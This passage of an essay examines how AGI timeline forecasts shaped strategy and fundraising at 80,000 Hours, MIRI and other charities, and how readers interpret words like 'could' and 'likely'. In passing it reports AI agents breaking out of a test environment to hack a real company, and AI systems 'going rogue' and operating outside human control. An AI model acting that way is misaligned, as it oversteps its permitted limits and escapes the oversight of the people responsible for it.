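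The same reader argued that the near date was a reason not to make the change. If transformative AI is only five years away, people who have spent their careers on nuclear weapons or pandemics need to do their best work now, whether or not they accept the forecast. This is a good argument for helping existing specialists, but a weaker one for writing new introductions to nuclear policy, since a newcomer might need most of the five years to become useful.

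The staff member who replied agreed that this work remained important and that the change had real drawbacks. 80,000 Hours hadn't ruled out a separate site, but it first had to decide how to use its existing staff and website. A colleague pointed out that a new site would take time and work to set up and would need to build an audience, and that the change felt urgent. Spending two years finding readers is a serious delay if AGI might arrive in five years, but it hardly matters if AGI is twenty years away, in which case the old reputation is worth protecting.

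Other readers worried that the change would narrow the organisation's audience. Many people come to effective altruism through global health or animal welfare and become interested in AI only later, so an organisation that starts with AGI may lose them. A staff member said they shared this worry but thought the change was worth it overall. Staff also hoped to reach people who were already thinking about AI but had never been interested in effective altruism.

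A staff member conceded that 80,000 Hours' reputation might suffer if AI levelled off at impressive but not transformative abilities, and said that slow progress would probably be worse for the organisation's impact but better for the world. Another staff member expected that many people would have to "eat non-zero crow" in that case, but didn't want to hide what staff believed to protect the organisation's reputation. One reader asked why people counted only the possible damage, when being early and right about AI would improve its reputation.

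These risks are not quite symmetrical. Someone who took up AI policy in 2025 because of the 2030 date may feel misled in 2031 if AGI has not arrived, even though 80,000 Hours called the date "far from guaranteed". Readers tend to remember a date better than its qualification. An organisation that publishes a probability is easier to defend afterwards, but in 2025 the only one 80,000 Hours could cite was Todd's.

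A commenter on the Forum version of Todd's article also criticised his use of company leaders' forecasts, comparing them with Elon Musk's promises of full self-driving, which had been about a year away almost every year since 2015. The reply was that the superforecasters' estimates the commenter preferred dated from 2022, before ChatGPT. That explains why those estimates might put AGI too late, but it doesn't show that the executives are reliable. The comparison with Musk works less well for Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, because his expected date stayed roughly the same. He said in January 2025 that AGI was probably three to five years away and in June 2026 that it was "only a few years out".

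80,000 Hours presented the change as already decided. One commenter saw a tension between its role as a core part of the effective altruism movement and its independence to set its own priorities. A staff member said that 80,000 Hours had published the strategy partly so that other organisations could assess it and coordinate their plans. This helped them fill the gap left by the change, but they had little say in the decision.

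### What would make it change back?

80,000 Hours called the strategy a "bet" and said it would need fairly strong evidence to abandon it. It planned to identify signs that it was going in the wrong direction, such as new information about the likely course of AI or about its own influence. It did not name any specific signs in the announcement or set a deadline for doing so, though it promised to revisit its goals after 2025.

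Unless an organisation states in advance what would make it change course, it can explain away each disappointment as a delay. Todd's article contains most of what 80,000 Hours would have needed to set such a condition. The organisation could have said, for example, that it would resume work on other causes if the length of task AI can complete grew by less than 50% in two years, or if spending on computing power levelled off while AI still couldn't do much AI research. Either result would mean that the mechanism behind the 2030 date had stopped working, though it wouldn't prove that AGI was far away. Readers could have checked for both without agreeing on a definition of AGI.

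So far, 80,000 Hours has had little reason to reverse the reorganisation. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concluded that AI had progressed faster than he had forecast.

### Todd's three scenarios in 2026

In October 2026, Todd published a revised version of his article under the more neutral title *Will we have AGI by 2030?*. He now defined AGI as AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people, a higher bar than matching them at most knowledge work. He also withdrew the 2025 version's citation of a study in which an AI tool made leading materials scientists about 80% faster at finding new materials. MIT had since said it had no confidence in the study's data.

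He replaced his two scenarios with three. In the fast one, which he gave 40%, AI has transformative effects within the next few years, perhaps in 2027. In the medium one, at 30%, progress starts to slow around 2029 but transformative AI still arrives before 2036. The other 30% covers everything else, including a long scenario in which AI automates much work but the world otherwise looks fairly normal for decades. The estimates assumed no major pause, and he thought each could easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

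Todd probably hadn't become more sceptical when he lowered his estimate from 50% to 40%, after 18 months of faster progress than he had expected. The fast scenario ends around 2029, slightly earlier than the "by around 2030" of the first version, so some of what he had counted as early would now fall into the medium scenario. A change of ten points is also well within the range his estimate varied from day to day. He had also revised the limits he expected, and now doubted that the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, could support more than about 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, computing power would grow by about 50% a year, down from a three- to fivefold increase each year.

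For somebody planning a career, the size of the daily variation in Todd's estimate matters more than the central figure. If work done before transformative AI is worth three times as much in the fast scenario as in the others, that scenario accounts for 67% of the value when Todd gives it a 40% chance, 35% on a day when he gives it 15%, and 85% on a day when he gives it 65%. A two-year master's degree could therefore look sensible one day and reckless a few days later. This is a good reason to plan around when one's own impact would peak, as Todd advised in his Cognitive Revolution interview, and to choose a plan that does tolerably well in all three scenarios.

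80,000 Hours' public wording is now more cautious about timelines than Todd's. Its 2026 strategy keeps to the conservative date of 2040, whereas Todd gives a 70% chance of transformative AI before 2036. The title and short description of its main careers page, *How to use your career to reduce AI risk*, give no date and only offer advice on which jobs help. When people share the page on X, it appears under the heading "AGI poses extreme risks". In September 2026, the site's menu listed nine AI-focused careers ahead of all others, but global health, factory farming and climate change were still among the "core problems".

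### If there are only 6 to 12 months

A month after Todd's revision, Nikola Jurkovic, who has led workshops on planning for short timelines, estimated in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) that AI safety workers had far less time. He thought the median date for superintelligence was now perhaps early 2028 if nobody acted to slow it down. His main evidence was a METR report from earlier that month on how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. One researcher's extrapolation from it implied that real progress had overtaken the scenario *AI 2027*, which reaches the same speed-up only in March 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected timelines that several other people had revised in response to the report, along with the views of many sceptics.

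Jurkovic told people to choose work that could produce results within 6 to 12 months, sooner than his median date, because he expected AI to take over AI research and greatly accelerate it during 2027. He argued that if the leading company hasn't solved alignment by the time that happens, in many cases only a pause or a drastic slowing of development can prevent a catastrophe, and it has to be in place beforehand.

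Jurkovic thought most non-technical people in AI safety were working on plans that would take too long. He wanted them to persuade AI companies to slow down without waiting for governments, or to lobby California for a law or executive order. In the Hugging Face incident, AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked a real company. He thought lobbying the federal government would make sense only after an incident about ten times as severe. He recommended that technical researchers outside the companies develop the measurements a pause would need, such as how much AI research is automated, and investigate incidents and signs of misalignment. He thought some people should still work on alignment and control, in case superintelligence did arrive soon.

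A horizon this short rules out most of what career advisers usually recommend. If the median wait is 15 months and, as in the earlier PhD example, we assume for simplicity that the chance of arrival is constant in each period, a six-month project has a 76% chance of finishing before superintelligence, a one-year project 57%, a two-year master's degree 33% and a five-year PhD 6%. By the same reasoning, there is little point in founding a student group to train researchers for 2029, or in taking a job mainly for the credentials.

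Working within 6 to 12 months also rules out most legislation. After reading Jurkovic's post, Felix Moses began looking for ways to help in California, where, according to Jurkovic, only about 15 people were working full-time on AI safety law. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that the state's bills usually take effect the following January. To act within 6 to 12 months, supporters would need a two-thirds vote for an urgency clause, a place in the budget, an executive order or emergency powers. One law already passed creates a register of AI auditors, which doesn't start until 2029.

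Jurkovic had given similar advice in December 2024 in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, where his median estimate was three years until AI could do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. He advised people to consider skipping preparatory steps, for instance by applying straight to an AGI company instead of first spending a year at a less relevant one. He also told them not to neglect their health. When a reader asked whether one person could make any difference if AGI was so close, he replied that problems might be harder to solve in the time available, but that each extra person would add a larger share of the total effort.

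In February 2026 he added a note to the 2024 post moving his median later, to the end of 2029, because his predictions for 2025 had been "a bit too bullish". In November he moved it earlier, to the end of 2027. A reader who trusted the February estimate might reasonably have begun a two-year degree that autumn, but on the November estimate AGI would probably arrive before they finished.

That is a reason to be careful about irreversible decisions, such as leaving a degree programme that doesn't readmit students. It counts less against a six-month project, where a wrong forecast does little harm. Jurkovic's plan is also unusual in that its success would make his forecast obsolete, because his median assumes that nobody slows AI down. If the lobbying persuades companies to pause for several years, alignment researchers will have time for long projects, and the field will need the people who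 stayed in their PhDs.

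## 2023–2026: Fundraising once AGI seemed close

Almost three years before Jurkovic's post, MIRI had concluded that alignment researchers would probably run out of time unless governments stopped AI development. MIRI (2024) announced in its January strategy update that it would put public communication and policy ahead of research. It now sought an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

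In 2023, some of MIRI's staff found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected, so it seemed more plausible that people could build AGI with few or no new ideas. The public and politicians also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had predicted. When its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a forum at the US Senate, the majority leader opened it by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday. MIRI still thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but chose it because every other plan looked worse.

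The update said that people would "soon" develop AI smarter than themselves. A footnote explained that "soon" meant AGI might well be only a few years away and no longer seemed likely to be 30 or more. It also reported an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers. Their median estimate was 9 years, or about 2032, and the mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by one answer of 52.

MIRI's appeals to donors between 2015 and 2019 contained nothing this precise. In December 2015 it told donors that smarter-than-human AI "may be 50+ years away", which is roughly the same as its outlier estimate in 2023.

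Lisa Thiergart of MIRI dissented from the new strategy in another footnote. She didn't expect much regulation within one to three years, and thought MIRI would achieve more with technical research that could persuade government advisers and AI companies. Her objection depends partly on there being enough time for that research, which pays off in the medium to long term.

In May, MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy with the sentence "Meanwhile, the clock is ticking." It gave no date there, but said that companies were still building more powerful systems and that the laws it wanted were not close. MIRI also made a smaller request for an "off-switch", meaning the legal and technical means to halt AI development if governments ever decided to. This is an example of preparation urgency, because an off-switch takes years to build and so must be started well before it is needed, whenever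 that is.

### "We aren't in urgent need of more funds"

MIRI planned a fundraiser for late 2024 but dropped the idea. In December, it told donors that it didn't urgently need more funds (MIRI, 2024). It expected to end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years, because it had spent less than planned and its investments had done well. In the same post, MIRI called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier AI research.

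A charity can have plenty of money even if the world is in great danger, and MIRI deserves credit for separating its own finances from that danger when it could easily have let donors confuse the two. The only reason it gave for donating soon was that it didn't know whether people who had paid for mathematics would also pay for campaigning, and gifts over the next few months would help it find out.

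A donor who took the 2023 poll seriously might have asked why MIRI kept two years of spending in the bank. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year and the median wait is nine years, there is about a 14% chance that it arrives within two years, while MIRI still holds some of this money. MIRI says reserves let it hire people and start long projects with confidence. That seems a good enough reason to keep them if the chance is 14%. With a median of two years, the chance would be 50%, and saving this much would be hard to defend.

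### The first fundraiser in six years

By December 2025, MIRI's new strategy had produced more results. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Soares and Yudkowsky argue for a halt, had become a *New York Times* bestseller. MIRI's governance researchers had drafted an international agreement, and Bourgon had just testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. In the newsletter announcing the drive, MIRI (2025) wrote that "the mission is going well".

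MIRI (2025) explained its $6 million target with a budget. It expected to finish the year with $10 million and to spend about $8 million in 2026. It wanted two years of reserves, or $16 million, so it was $6 million short. Reaching a stretch target of $10 million would let it hire and experiment faster.

MIRI wrote that "the next few years may be an especially important window of opportunity", but gave neither a year nor a probability and didn't explain what would close the window. Superintelligence would close it, and so would politicians losing interest. The next sentences discuss how much the world has changed and whether old funders will support the new work, which suggests that MIRI meant a window for raising money. But a reader who already feared AGI by 2028 would naturally take it to mean that AGI was close.

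If MIRI's researchers still had a median of nine years, then under the constant-chance assumption AGI had about a one in five chance of arriving within the next three years. "May be an especially important window" is a mild description of those odds, so the appeal did not exaggerate MIRI's forecast, though donors would have learned more from the two-year-old footnote.

At $8 million a year, MIRI's $10 million would last until about the end of March 2027, so donations towards the gap would mostly fund the nine months after that. They could still affect hiring immediately, because MIRI said it didn't know whether to add one or two people to its communications team or many more, and that this depended partly on funding. But a donor who gave because AGI might come in 2026 would have misunderstood that the first $6 million was mostly for spending in 2027.

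The best reason to give before 31 December was a matching offer, not the prospect of AGI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had promised to match the first $1.6 million in gifts that arrived by then. If donors were going to fall short of that amount, waiting until January would have halved the value of a gift. By the same nine-year median, the chance that AGI would arrive during that month was about 0.6%.

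Donors also wanted to know what their money would fund. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the drive, MIRI (2025) answered that it planned to try things unlike anything it had done before. It said its record was therefore little help in judging them, except that the book had also been a new kind of project. The answer was honest, but it left donors relying on MIRI's judgement, much as they had in 2019, when its research was private.

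### A book about "if" rather than "when"

The central claim of Soares and Yudkowsky's book is that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The claim is the same whether somebody builds it in 2027 or 2060.

*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, in the book's online supplement, defends the decision not to give a date. It compares this position with that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who was the first to foresee nuclear chain reactions. When Szilard wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, he had no way of knowing that the first one would be ready to test in six years, though that information would have been very valuable.

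The comparison is good up to a point. Szilard's warning was worth acting on without a date, but the American government still had to decide how much to spend and how fast. It would have decided differently if he had thought the bomb was probably fifty years away, so even a rough estimate from him would have been useful.

On MIRI's website, *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* says that the arrival of superintelligence will probably stay uncertain until it is imminent or has already happened, as Yudkowsky argued in his fire-alarm essay. MIRI's *The Problem* goes further, saying that MIRI would be "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away.

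These phrases match the 2023 poll quite well. If the median is nine years and the yearly chance is constant, there is about a 14% chance of arrival within two years and a 21% chance of a wait longer than twenty. People should be uncomfortable ruling out an event with a 14% chance, and most would be moderately surprised by one with a 21% chance. The match isn't exact, because AI that outdoes every human is a higher bar than AGI and should come later.

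So MIRI had published a forecast, in words and in numbers, but kept it out of its fundraising. It does repeat a different number, the estimate in *The Problem* that the chance of human extinction is upward of 90% if governments don't act soon. Most readers will find that far more alarming than a median of 2032, so MIRI is very unlikely to have left out the date for fear of sounding extreme.

### Other charities at the end of 2025

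Forethought, which published Ord's essay on broad timelines, studies how people should handle the transition to superintelligent AI. In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Forethought asked for $3.9 million to continue its work on preventing coups carried out with AI, start work on subjects such as digital rights and space governance, and bring more people into the field. It already had enough to cover its basic budget until mid-December 2026. It wrote that money was "unusually helpful at the moment" because it was in the middle of a hiring round and might not be able to afford all the strong candidates it wanted.

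A donor can check that claim more easily than any forecast, by asking in the spring how many people Forethought hired and how many good candidates it turned away. The claim also fits what MacAskill and Taylor later wrote for Forethought, that donors will find it hard to spend large sums well in a hurry. Hiring three good researchers who are available now is one of the few ways a charity can put money to use quickly.

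The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), which works on preventing AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, asked for much less, seeking $400,000 to expand in 2026 and keep 12 months of reserves. Its plans included hiring one researcher in an area where the work includes watching for developments that would show it was time to intervene. This approach lets the organisation prepare without setting a date for when it will act.

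*Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* (habryka, 2025) relied heavily on lost income to make the case for donating to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. Lightcone also hosts the website of *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario in which AI takes over AI research within two years, so its appeal might have been expected to emphasise short timelines. Habryka argued that big institutional funders had cut their contributions for political reasons, not because they doubted Lightcone's effectiveness, and that money from individual donors was especially valuable because they were free of those pressures.

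Someone who thinks AGI is thirty years away could fully accept that argument if they agreed that Lightcone's work is useful and that he is right about the funders' reasons. The second condition is hard for outsiders to check, because they rarely hear the funder's side, and a charity that has lost a grant has a strong incentive to think the decision was political.

On the *March to Stop Superintelligence* page of the book's website, the organisers ask visitors to pledge to join a march for an international treaty, rather than to give money. They will schedule the march only if 100,000 people sign, and they write that this might happen soon, or "it might take months or years".

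The pledge is an attempt to build the kind of alarm that Katja Grace recommended in 2021, with a threshold that everyone knows in advance, so that nobody has to march alone and look foolish. The drawback is that the threshold measures support and has no connection with the state of AI. If *The Problem* is right that superhuman AI could arrive within a year or two, the 100,000th signature could easily come too late. The organisers say they will turn to other strategies if they don't reach 100,000.

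| Text | Wording about when to act | Kind of urgency |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, December 2024 | Not "in urgent need"; gifts in the next few months are informative | Mild funding-window |
| MIRI, December 2025 | The next few years "may be" an important window; matching ends on 31 December | Funding-window, perhaps with some date urgency |
| Forethought, 2025 | Money is "unusually helpful at the moment" because of a hiring round | Funding-window |
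| Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025 | Money for the 2026 expansion and a year's reserves | Ordinary budgeting |
| Lightcone, December 2025 | Institutional funders have cut back | Funding-window |
| March pledge | After 100,000 signatures, which "might take months or years" | Depends on public support |

### Extinction "within the next decade"

The most explicit date in the MIRI fundraising considered here comes from a supporter who doesn't appear to speak for MIRI. The donation site Every.org lets supporters set up their own fundraisers for a charity, and its page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* includes one called "Prevent Artificial Life". In it, the supporter says that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other leading researchers have signed a warning that superintelligence could cause human extinction "within the next decade".

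Hinton and Bengio signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023, which gives no date. An open letter from October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. As quoted by Euronews (2025), the letter lists "potential human extinction" among the concerns, without giving a date. MIRI quotes Hinton separately as suggesting a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years.

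The supporter took a warning that many people had signed and added a ten-year timescale that the signatories hadn't endorsed. This makes one person's fear look like the agreed view of a field. The forecast itself isn't absurd, since Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), covers the same ten years.

MIRI's own profile, on the same page, errs in the opposite direction. It is years out of date and describes MIRI as a mathematical research group whose researchers are "relatively agnostic" about how many years away smarter-than-human AI is. A few lines further down, a visitor can read that everyone may be dead in ten years. Neither statement matches what MIRI's researchers said in the 2023 poll.

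The supporter's appeal had raised nothing. One donor on the page explained a gift to MIRI by citing a forecaster who put the chance of an AI takeover "this century" at about 35%, so a near date did not prompt that gift.

### 2026: a political opening

MIRI's 2025 fundraiser fell short of $6 million, but much larger gifts in early 2026 helped to roughly triple its reserves, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Since then, MIRI has mostly asked for things other than money.

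MIRI staff wrote in the June 2026 newsletter, *Announcing: AI StopWatch*, that "now is an excellent time" to contact political representatives and ask them to support a halt, because Anthropic had just said it would be good for the world to have the option of pausing AI development, and the press had paid attention. This resembles the urgency of a funding window, except that the limited resource is politicians' attention, which, like a hiring round, passes whether or not AGI is near.

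More openings followed when Anthropic's chief executive signed the July petition on pacing AI development (Dom, 2026) and Coxon resigned in September. MIRI started its autumn post *Meeting the moment* with these events and a series of incidents in which AI systems had gone rogue, and declared that the global conversation on AI had begun.

MIRI's tone grew more urgent too. It gave away 1,000 copies of the e-book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting", a joke implying that survival to 2026 could not be taken for granted. In a memo on why nobody could simply unplug a rogue AI, it wrote that AI agents will "soon" become self-sufficient and able to operate outside human control, hedging only with "likely". In January 2024, MIRI had defined "soon", when applied to AGI, as anything from a few years to nearly thirty. Readers of the memo can't tell whether MIRI now means a narrower range.

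MIRI had not posted a year-end appeal on its updates page by 3 December 2026. It had less reason to do so after such large gifts, whatever its staff thought about 2027.

### Do campaigners need a date?

Campaigners may do better to stop arguing about timelines altogether. A treaty, an off-switch and a way to monitor AI chips would take years to set up, and the world would need them whether superintelligence arrives in 2028 or 2040. Debates about the year take up time in interviews and meetings that campaigners could use to explain the danger. They also give politicians an excuse, because a politician who has been told "2027" may find an expert who says 2045 and conclude that there is nothing to do.

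A campaign built on a specific year could also lose credibility if that year passes without AGI. A commenter on MIRI's January 2024 update had a similar worry about its emphasis on the difficulty of alignment. If MIRI leaned on that too heavily and researchers then appeared to make progress, the commenter feared, it would lose so much credibility that it couldn't switch to another message. The claim "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" names no year, so it won't become outdated when a particular date passes.

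A campaign that never mentions timing is durable, but it also gives the public one less way to find out if it is wrong. Commenting on MIRI's communications strategy, another reader complained that MIRI rarely predicts anything that people could check before the catastrophe. Others replied that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it, just as the climate in 2100 is easier to predict than the weather in two months. One of the sceptics pointed out that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also say where it will be next month. Similarly, somebody who forecasts the climate for 2100 will have a forecast for 2040.

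The case for a halt also depends on timelines more than it appears to. MIRI staff wrote in the *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that they had changed strategy because they were increasingly pessimistic that people would solve alignment "in time". One participant in the discussion of the January update was comfortable relying on that premise, but admitted they would be much less keen on government intervention without it. If superintelligence were 150 years away, researchers would have a far better chance of solving the problem first, and a worldwide ban in 2026 would be very hard to justify.

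The case for a treaty needs a rough upper limit on AGI timelines. Whether the median forecast is 2030 or 2038 hardly matters, but a median of 2138 would make a considerable difference. Campaigners could reasonably state a limit and decline to be more precise. They would still disagree about tactics, because a treaty is little use to someone who expects superintelligence in 15 months. Jurkovic told such people to press the companies instead.

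Donors can't leave the question there, because they have to choose between giving now and investing the money to give later. Suppose that a gift is useless once superintelligence exists, that its chance of arriving is the same each year, and that everything else about the charity stays the same. With a return of *r* a year and a median wait of *M* years, a dollar kept for *t* years is worth

(1 + *r*)^*t* × 2^(−*t*/*M*)

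compared with a dollar given today. The money doubles at a steady rate while the chance that it will still be useful halves at a steady rate, so the donor should give now if *M* is shorter than the time the money takes to double. At 5% a year above inflation, that is about 14 years.

Under the MIRI researchers' median forecast of nine years until superintelligence, a dollar kept for five years is worth 87 cents, so the donor should give now. If the median is thirty years, the dollar is worth $1.14 and the donor should wait. Two people who agree with everything in the book could therefore act differently because one expects superintelligence in 2035 and the other in 2056.

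Shorter timelines strengthen the case for early funding less than talk of a closing window suggests. In 2015, Soares preferred $10 million at once to $20 million in five years. With a nine-year median, the later sum would still be worth $13.6 million after discounting for the chance that AGI arrives first, so even MIRI's much shorter 2023 timeline wouldn't justify his preference by itself. The rest of the justification has to come from the state of the field, as it did in 2015.

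A short timeline can also be a reason not to give. With the proceeds of the December drive and the large gifts of early 2026, the $10 million that MIRI already expected to have rises to about $26 million, which would last until the spring of 2029 at its 2026 budget. MIRI plans to grow, so it will probably spend the money faster. But a donor in December 2026 who is convinced that superintelligence will arrive by 2028 might do better to give to a group that would otherwise run out of money the following summer.

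## How readers interpret "plausible", "could" and "by 2030"

A donor choosing between giving now and later needs a probability, but most appeals use words such as "could" or "may". Psychologists and intelligence officials have measured the probabilities people assign to such words. They used sentences about wars, floods, oil prices and laptop batteries rather than AGI, so applying their results to AI timelines is an inference.

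### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the planner, who had assumed much lower odds, as had his colleagues. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

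Kent and a colleague drew up a table that gave percentages for five phrases, from "almost certain" at about 93% to "almost certainly not" at about 7%, with "probable" at about 75%. Some colleagues liked it and others laughed. Kent called his opponents "poets", but admitted they had one good argument, which was that many readers would miss the intended precision however carefully he wrote. Even people who wanted fixed meanings chose different ones. Analysts of aerial photographs, for example, had defined "possible" to mean roughly what Kent meant by "probable".

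In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to put a percentage on each of 41 expressions, several of which also appear in texts about AI timelines.

| Expression | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it | Use in a text about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will | 100% | 91% | Anthropic's website: powerful AI "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" |
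| Likely | 70% | 83% | 80,000 Hours' 2026 strategy: very capable AI will likely exist by 2040 |
| Good chance | 70% | 81% | 80,000 Hours' newsletter: "a good chance that AGI won't be here by 2030" |
| May | 50% | 73% | MIRI in 2015: smarter-than-human AI "may be 50+ years away" |
| Might | 50% | 66% | Google DeepMind's hiring post: AGI "might come soon" |
| Could | 50% | 60% | OpenAI's hiring call: superintelligence "could arrive this decade" |
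| Possibly | 50% | 53% | |
| Serious possibility | 60%, with a second peak | 49% | |

The analysts agreed fairly well about "likely" but poorly about "could" and "possibly". Most of their answers for "possibly" were between 10% and 80%. Anthropic used "could" in its White House submission but changed it on its website to "will", which nearly all the analysts put at 90% or more. If readers of 80,000 Hours' newsletter understood "a good chance" as the analysts did, they would have taken it to mean a 20% to 40% chance of AGI by 2030, somewhat below Todd's 50:50.

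The 50% figure for "possibly" and "could" may partly reflect how Wark recorded the answers. Analysts could mark several neighbouring figures, and Wark recorded the average, so an analyst who thought "possibly" covered everything from 10% to 90% was recorded as answering 50%. Some of these answers therefore mean "almost anything" rather than "as likely as not".

### Definitions help less than numbers in the sentence

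The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, publishes definitions of the kind Kent wanted. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the terms this way. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability the writers meant. One group saw only the sentences, a second could also open the table of definitions at any time, and two more saw a range of numbers beside each term.

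When the sentence gave no numbers, readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the official definitions. A quarter of them put "very likely" below 70%, and the median answer for "very unlikely" was 33%, more than three times the official maximum. The table of definitions helped only a little. Printing the ranges in the sentence lowered the median for "very unlikely" to 17% and cut the share of best guesses outside the official ranges from 53% to 41%.

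Budescu and others repeated the comparison in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses (Budescu 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). In all 25 samples, readers' answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and putting numbers beside the words again helped. Budescu partly blames the IPCC's definitions, because in ordinary use "very likely" covers a much wider range than 90% to 100%.

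Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar experiment with 924 members of the public, mostly in Australia, using sentences from American intelligence reports. They measured how far each reader's range for a term overlapped with the official one. The overlap averaged 32% with no definitions, 39% with a link to a table of definitions and 66% with the numbers in brackets after the word. Fewer than half of the readers given the link clicked on it. Readers also shifted terms towards the middle of the scale less consistently than in the climate studies, and took plain "likely" and "unlikely" to be more extreme than the official definitions.

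If the same holds for AGI, readers will most misunderstand people who are nearly certain that it will or won't arrive. When a sceptic calls AGI by 2030 "very unlikely" and means 5%, some readers may think the sceptic means one chance in three. A glossary elsewhere on the website would do little to correct that.

### What a phrase draws attention to

Two phrases can suggest similar probabilities and still direct a reader's attention to opposite outcomes. In his lecture *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen (2025) describes an early demonstration with two imaginary forecasters. One says it is "possible" that the oil price will reach $20 in October, and the other says it is "not quite certain". Two-thirds of the people he asked thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. He told another group that the price did reach $20, and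 two-thirds of them said the first forecaster had been more right.

Teigen's explanation is that "possible" and "a chance" make people think about the event happening, while "uncertain" and "not quite certain" make them think about it failing to happen. He tests a phrase by asking people to continue a sentence containing it with "because". In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues used a version of this test with 301 people in Britain. Readers put the chance of a flood at about 19% when the forecast called it "unlikely" and about 15% when it mentioned "a small possibility". But 91% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why the flood wouldn't happen, compared with 21% of those who read "a small possibility".

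The wording can also affect choices. Wintle and colleagues cite a medical example in which almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment with "some possibility" of working as one whose effect was "quite uncertain". Other people gave the two phrases the same probability. But in one of the climate experiments, readers were about equally concerned with either wording.

In its March 2025 announcement, 80,000 Hours described AGI by 2030 as "plausible" but "far from guaranteed". "Plausible" probably makes readers think of AGI arriving, and "far from guaranteed" of it failing to arrive. If AGI does arrive by then, people will probably remember a writer who called it "plausible" as having been right, even if another who called it "far from guaranteed" thought it more likely.

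### "Could" and the edge of the range

People often use "can" and "could" for the most extreme outcome they think worth mentioning. Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, showed people how long a set of laptop batteries had lasted, from 1.5 to 3.5 hours. Participants tended to write that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5, although few batteries did. Teigen, Filkuková and Hohle (2018), in *It can become 5 °C warmer*, found the same pattern in climate forecasts in English and Norwegian, including with "could", "may" and "possible". People used these words for the top of the range regardless of its probability, yet thought such outcomes had a substantial chance.

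Even the same person can use a word in one sense and interpret it in another. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) describes an earlier study in which participants looked at a range of sea-level forecasts and completed a sentence about what was "possible". They chose a rise of 45 cm, which made up 10% of the outcomes they had seen, but later estimated that this rise had a 50% chance of occurring.

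The effect depends on the word and on the listener. When Juanchich and colleagues let 114 people in Britain choose their own phrase as well as the number, only about 15% of predictions were extreme, and most people described the middle of the range. In another study they cite, participants told a landlord the highest rent a flat could fetch and a prospective tenant the lowest.

The earliest date is the extreme that matters most in an appeal about AGI. Someone who thinks AGI will come between 2028 and 2060 might complete "AGI could arrive by..." with a year near 2028, particularly when speaking to people who might help prepare for it. MIRI avoided this in 2016 by giving both ends of the range, "15 years away, or 150 years". Anthropic's submission used "as soon as" to show that its date was the early end of a range.

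A battery sentence describes a single outcome, such as lasting 3.5 hours, whereas a timeline sentence that says "by 2030" also covers every earlier date. If a forecast gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, the chance that it arrives in 2030 itself may be only 2% or 3%. A listener is right to raise the number because the sentence covers several years, but that doesn't justify going from 10% to 50%.

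"Likely" causes a different confusion, because people apply it to the middle of a range even when the middle is improbable. When Teigen showed people a forecast of road-building costs and asked about the central band, which had a 16% chance, 79% called it likely. Similarly, someone like Kokotajlo, whose most probable year for AGI was 2028, might say that AGI is "likely in 2028" while giving it only a 27% chance of arriving by then.

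### "It is plausible that AGI will be developed by 2030"

This sentence, a close paraphrase of 80,000 Hours' announcement, contains three vague terms. The first, "plausible", is not on Kent's or Wark's list, nor among the terms in the IPCC or intelligence-report experiments. The nearest tested word is probably "possible". Readers may take "plausible" to mean a somewhat higher probability, since a plausible story is one that a sensible person might believe.

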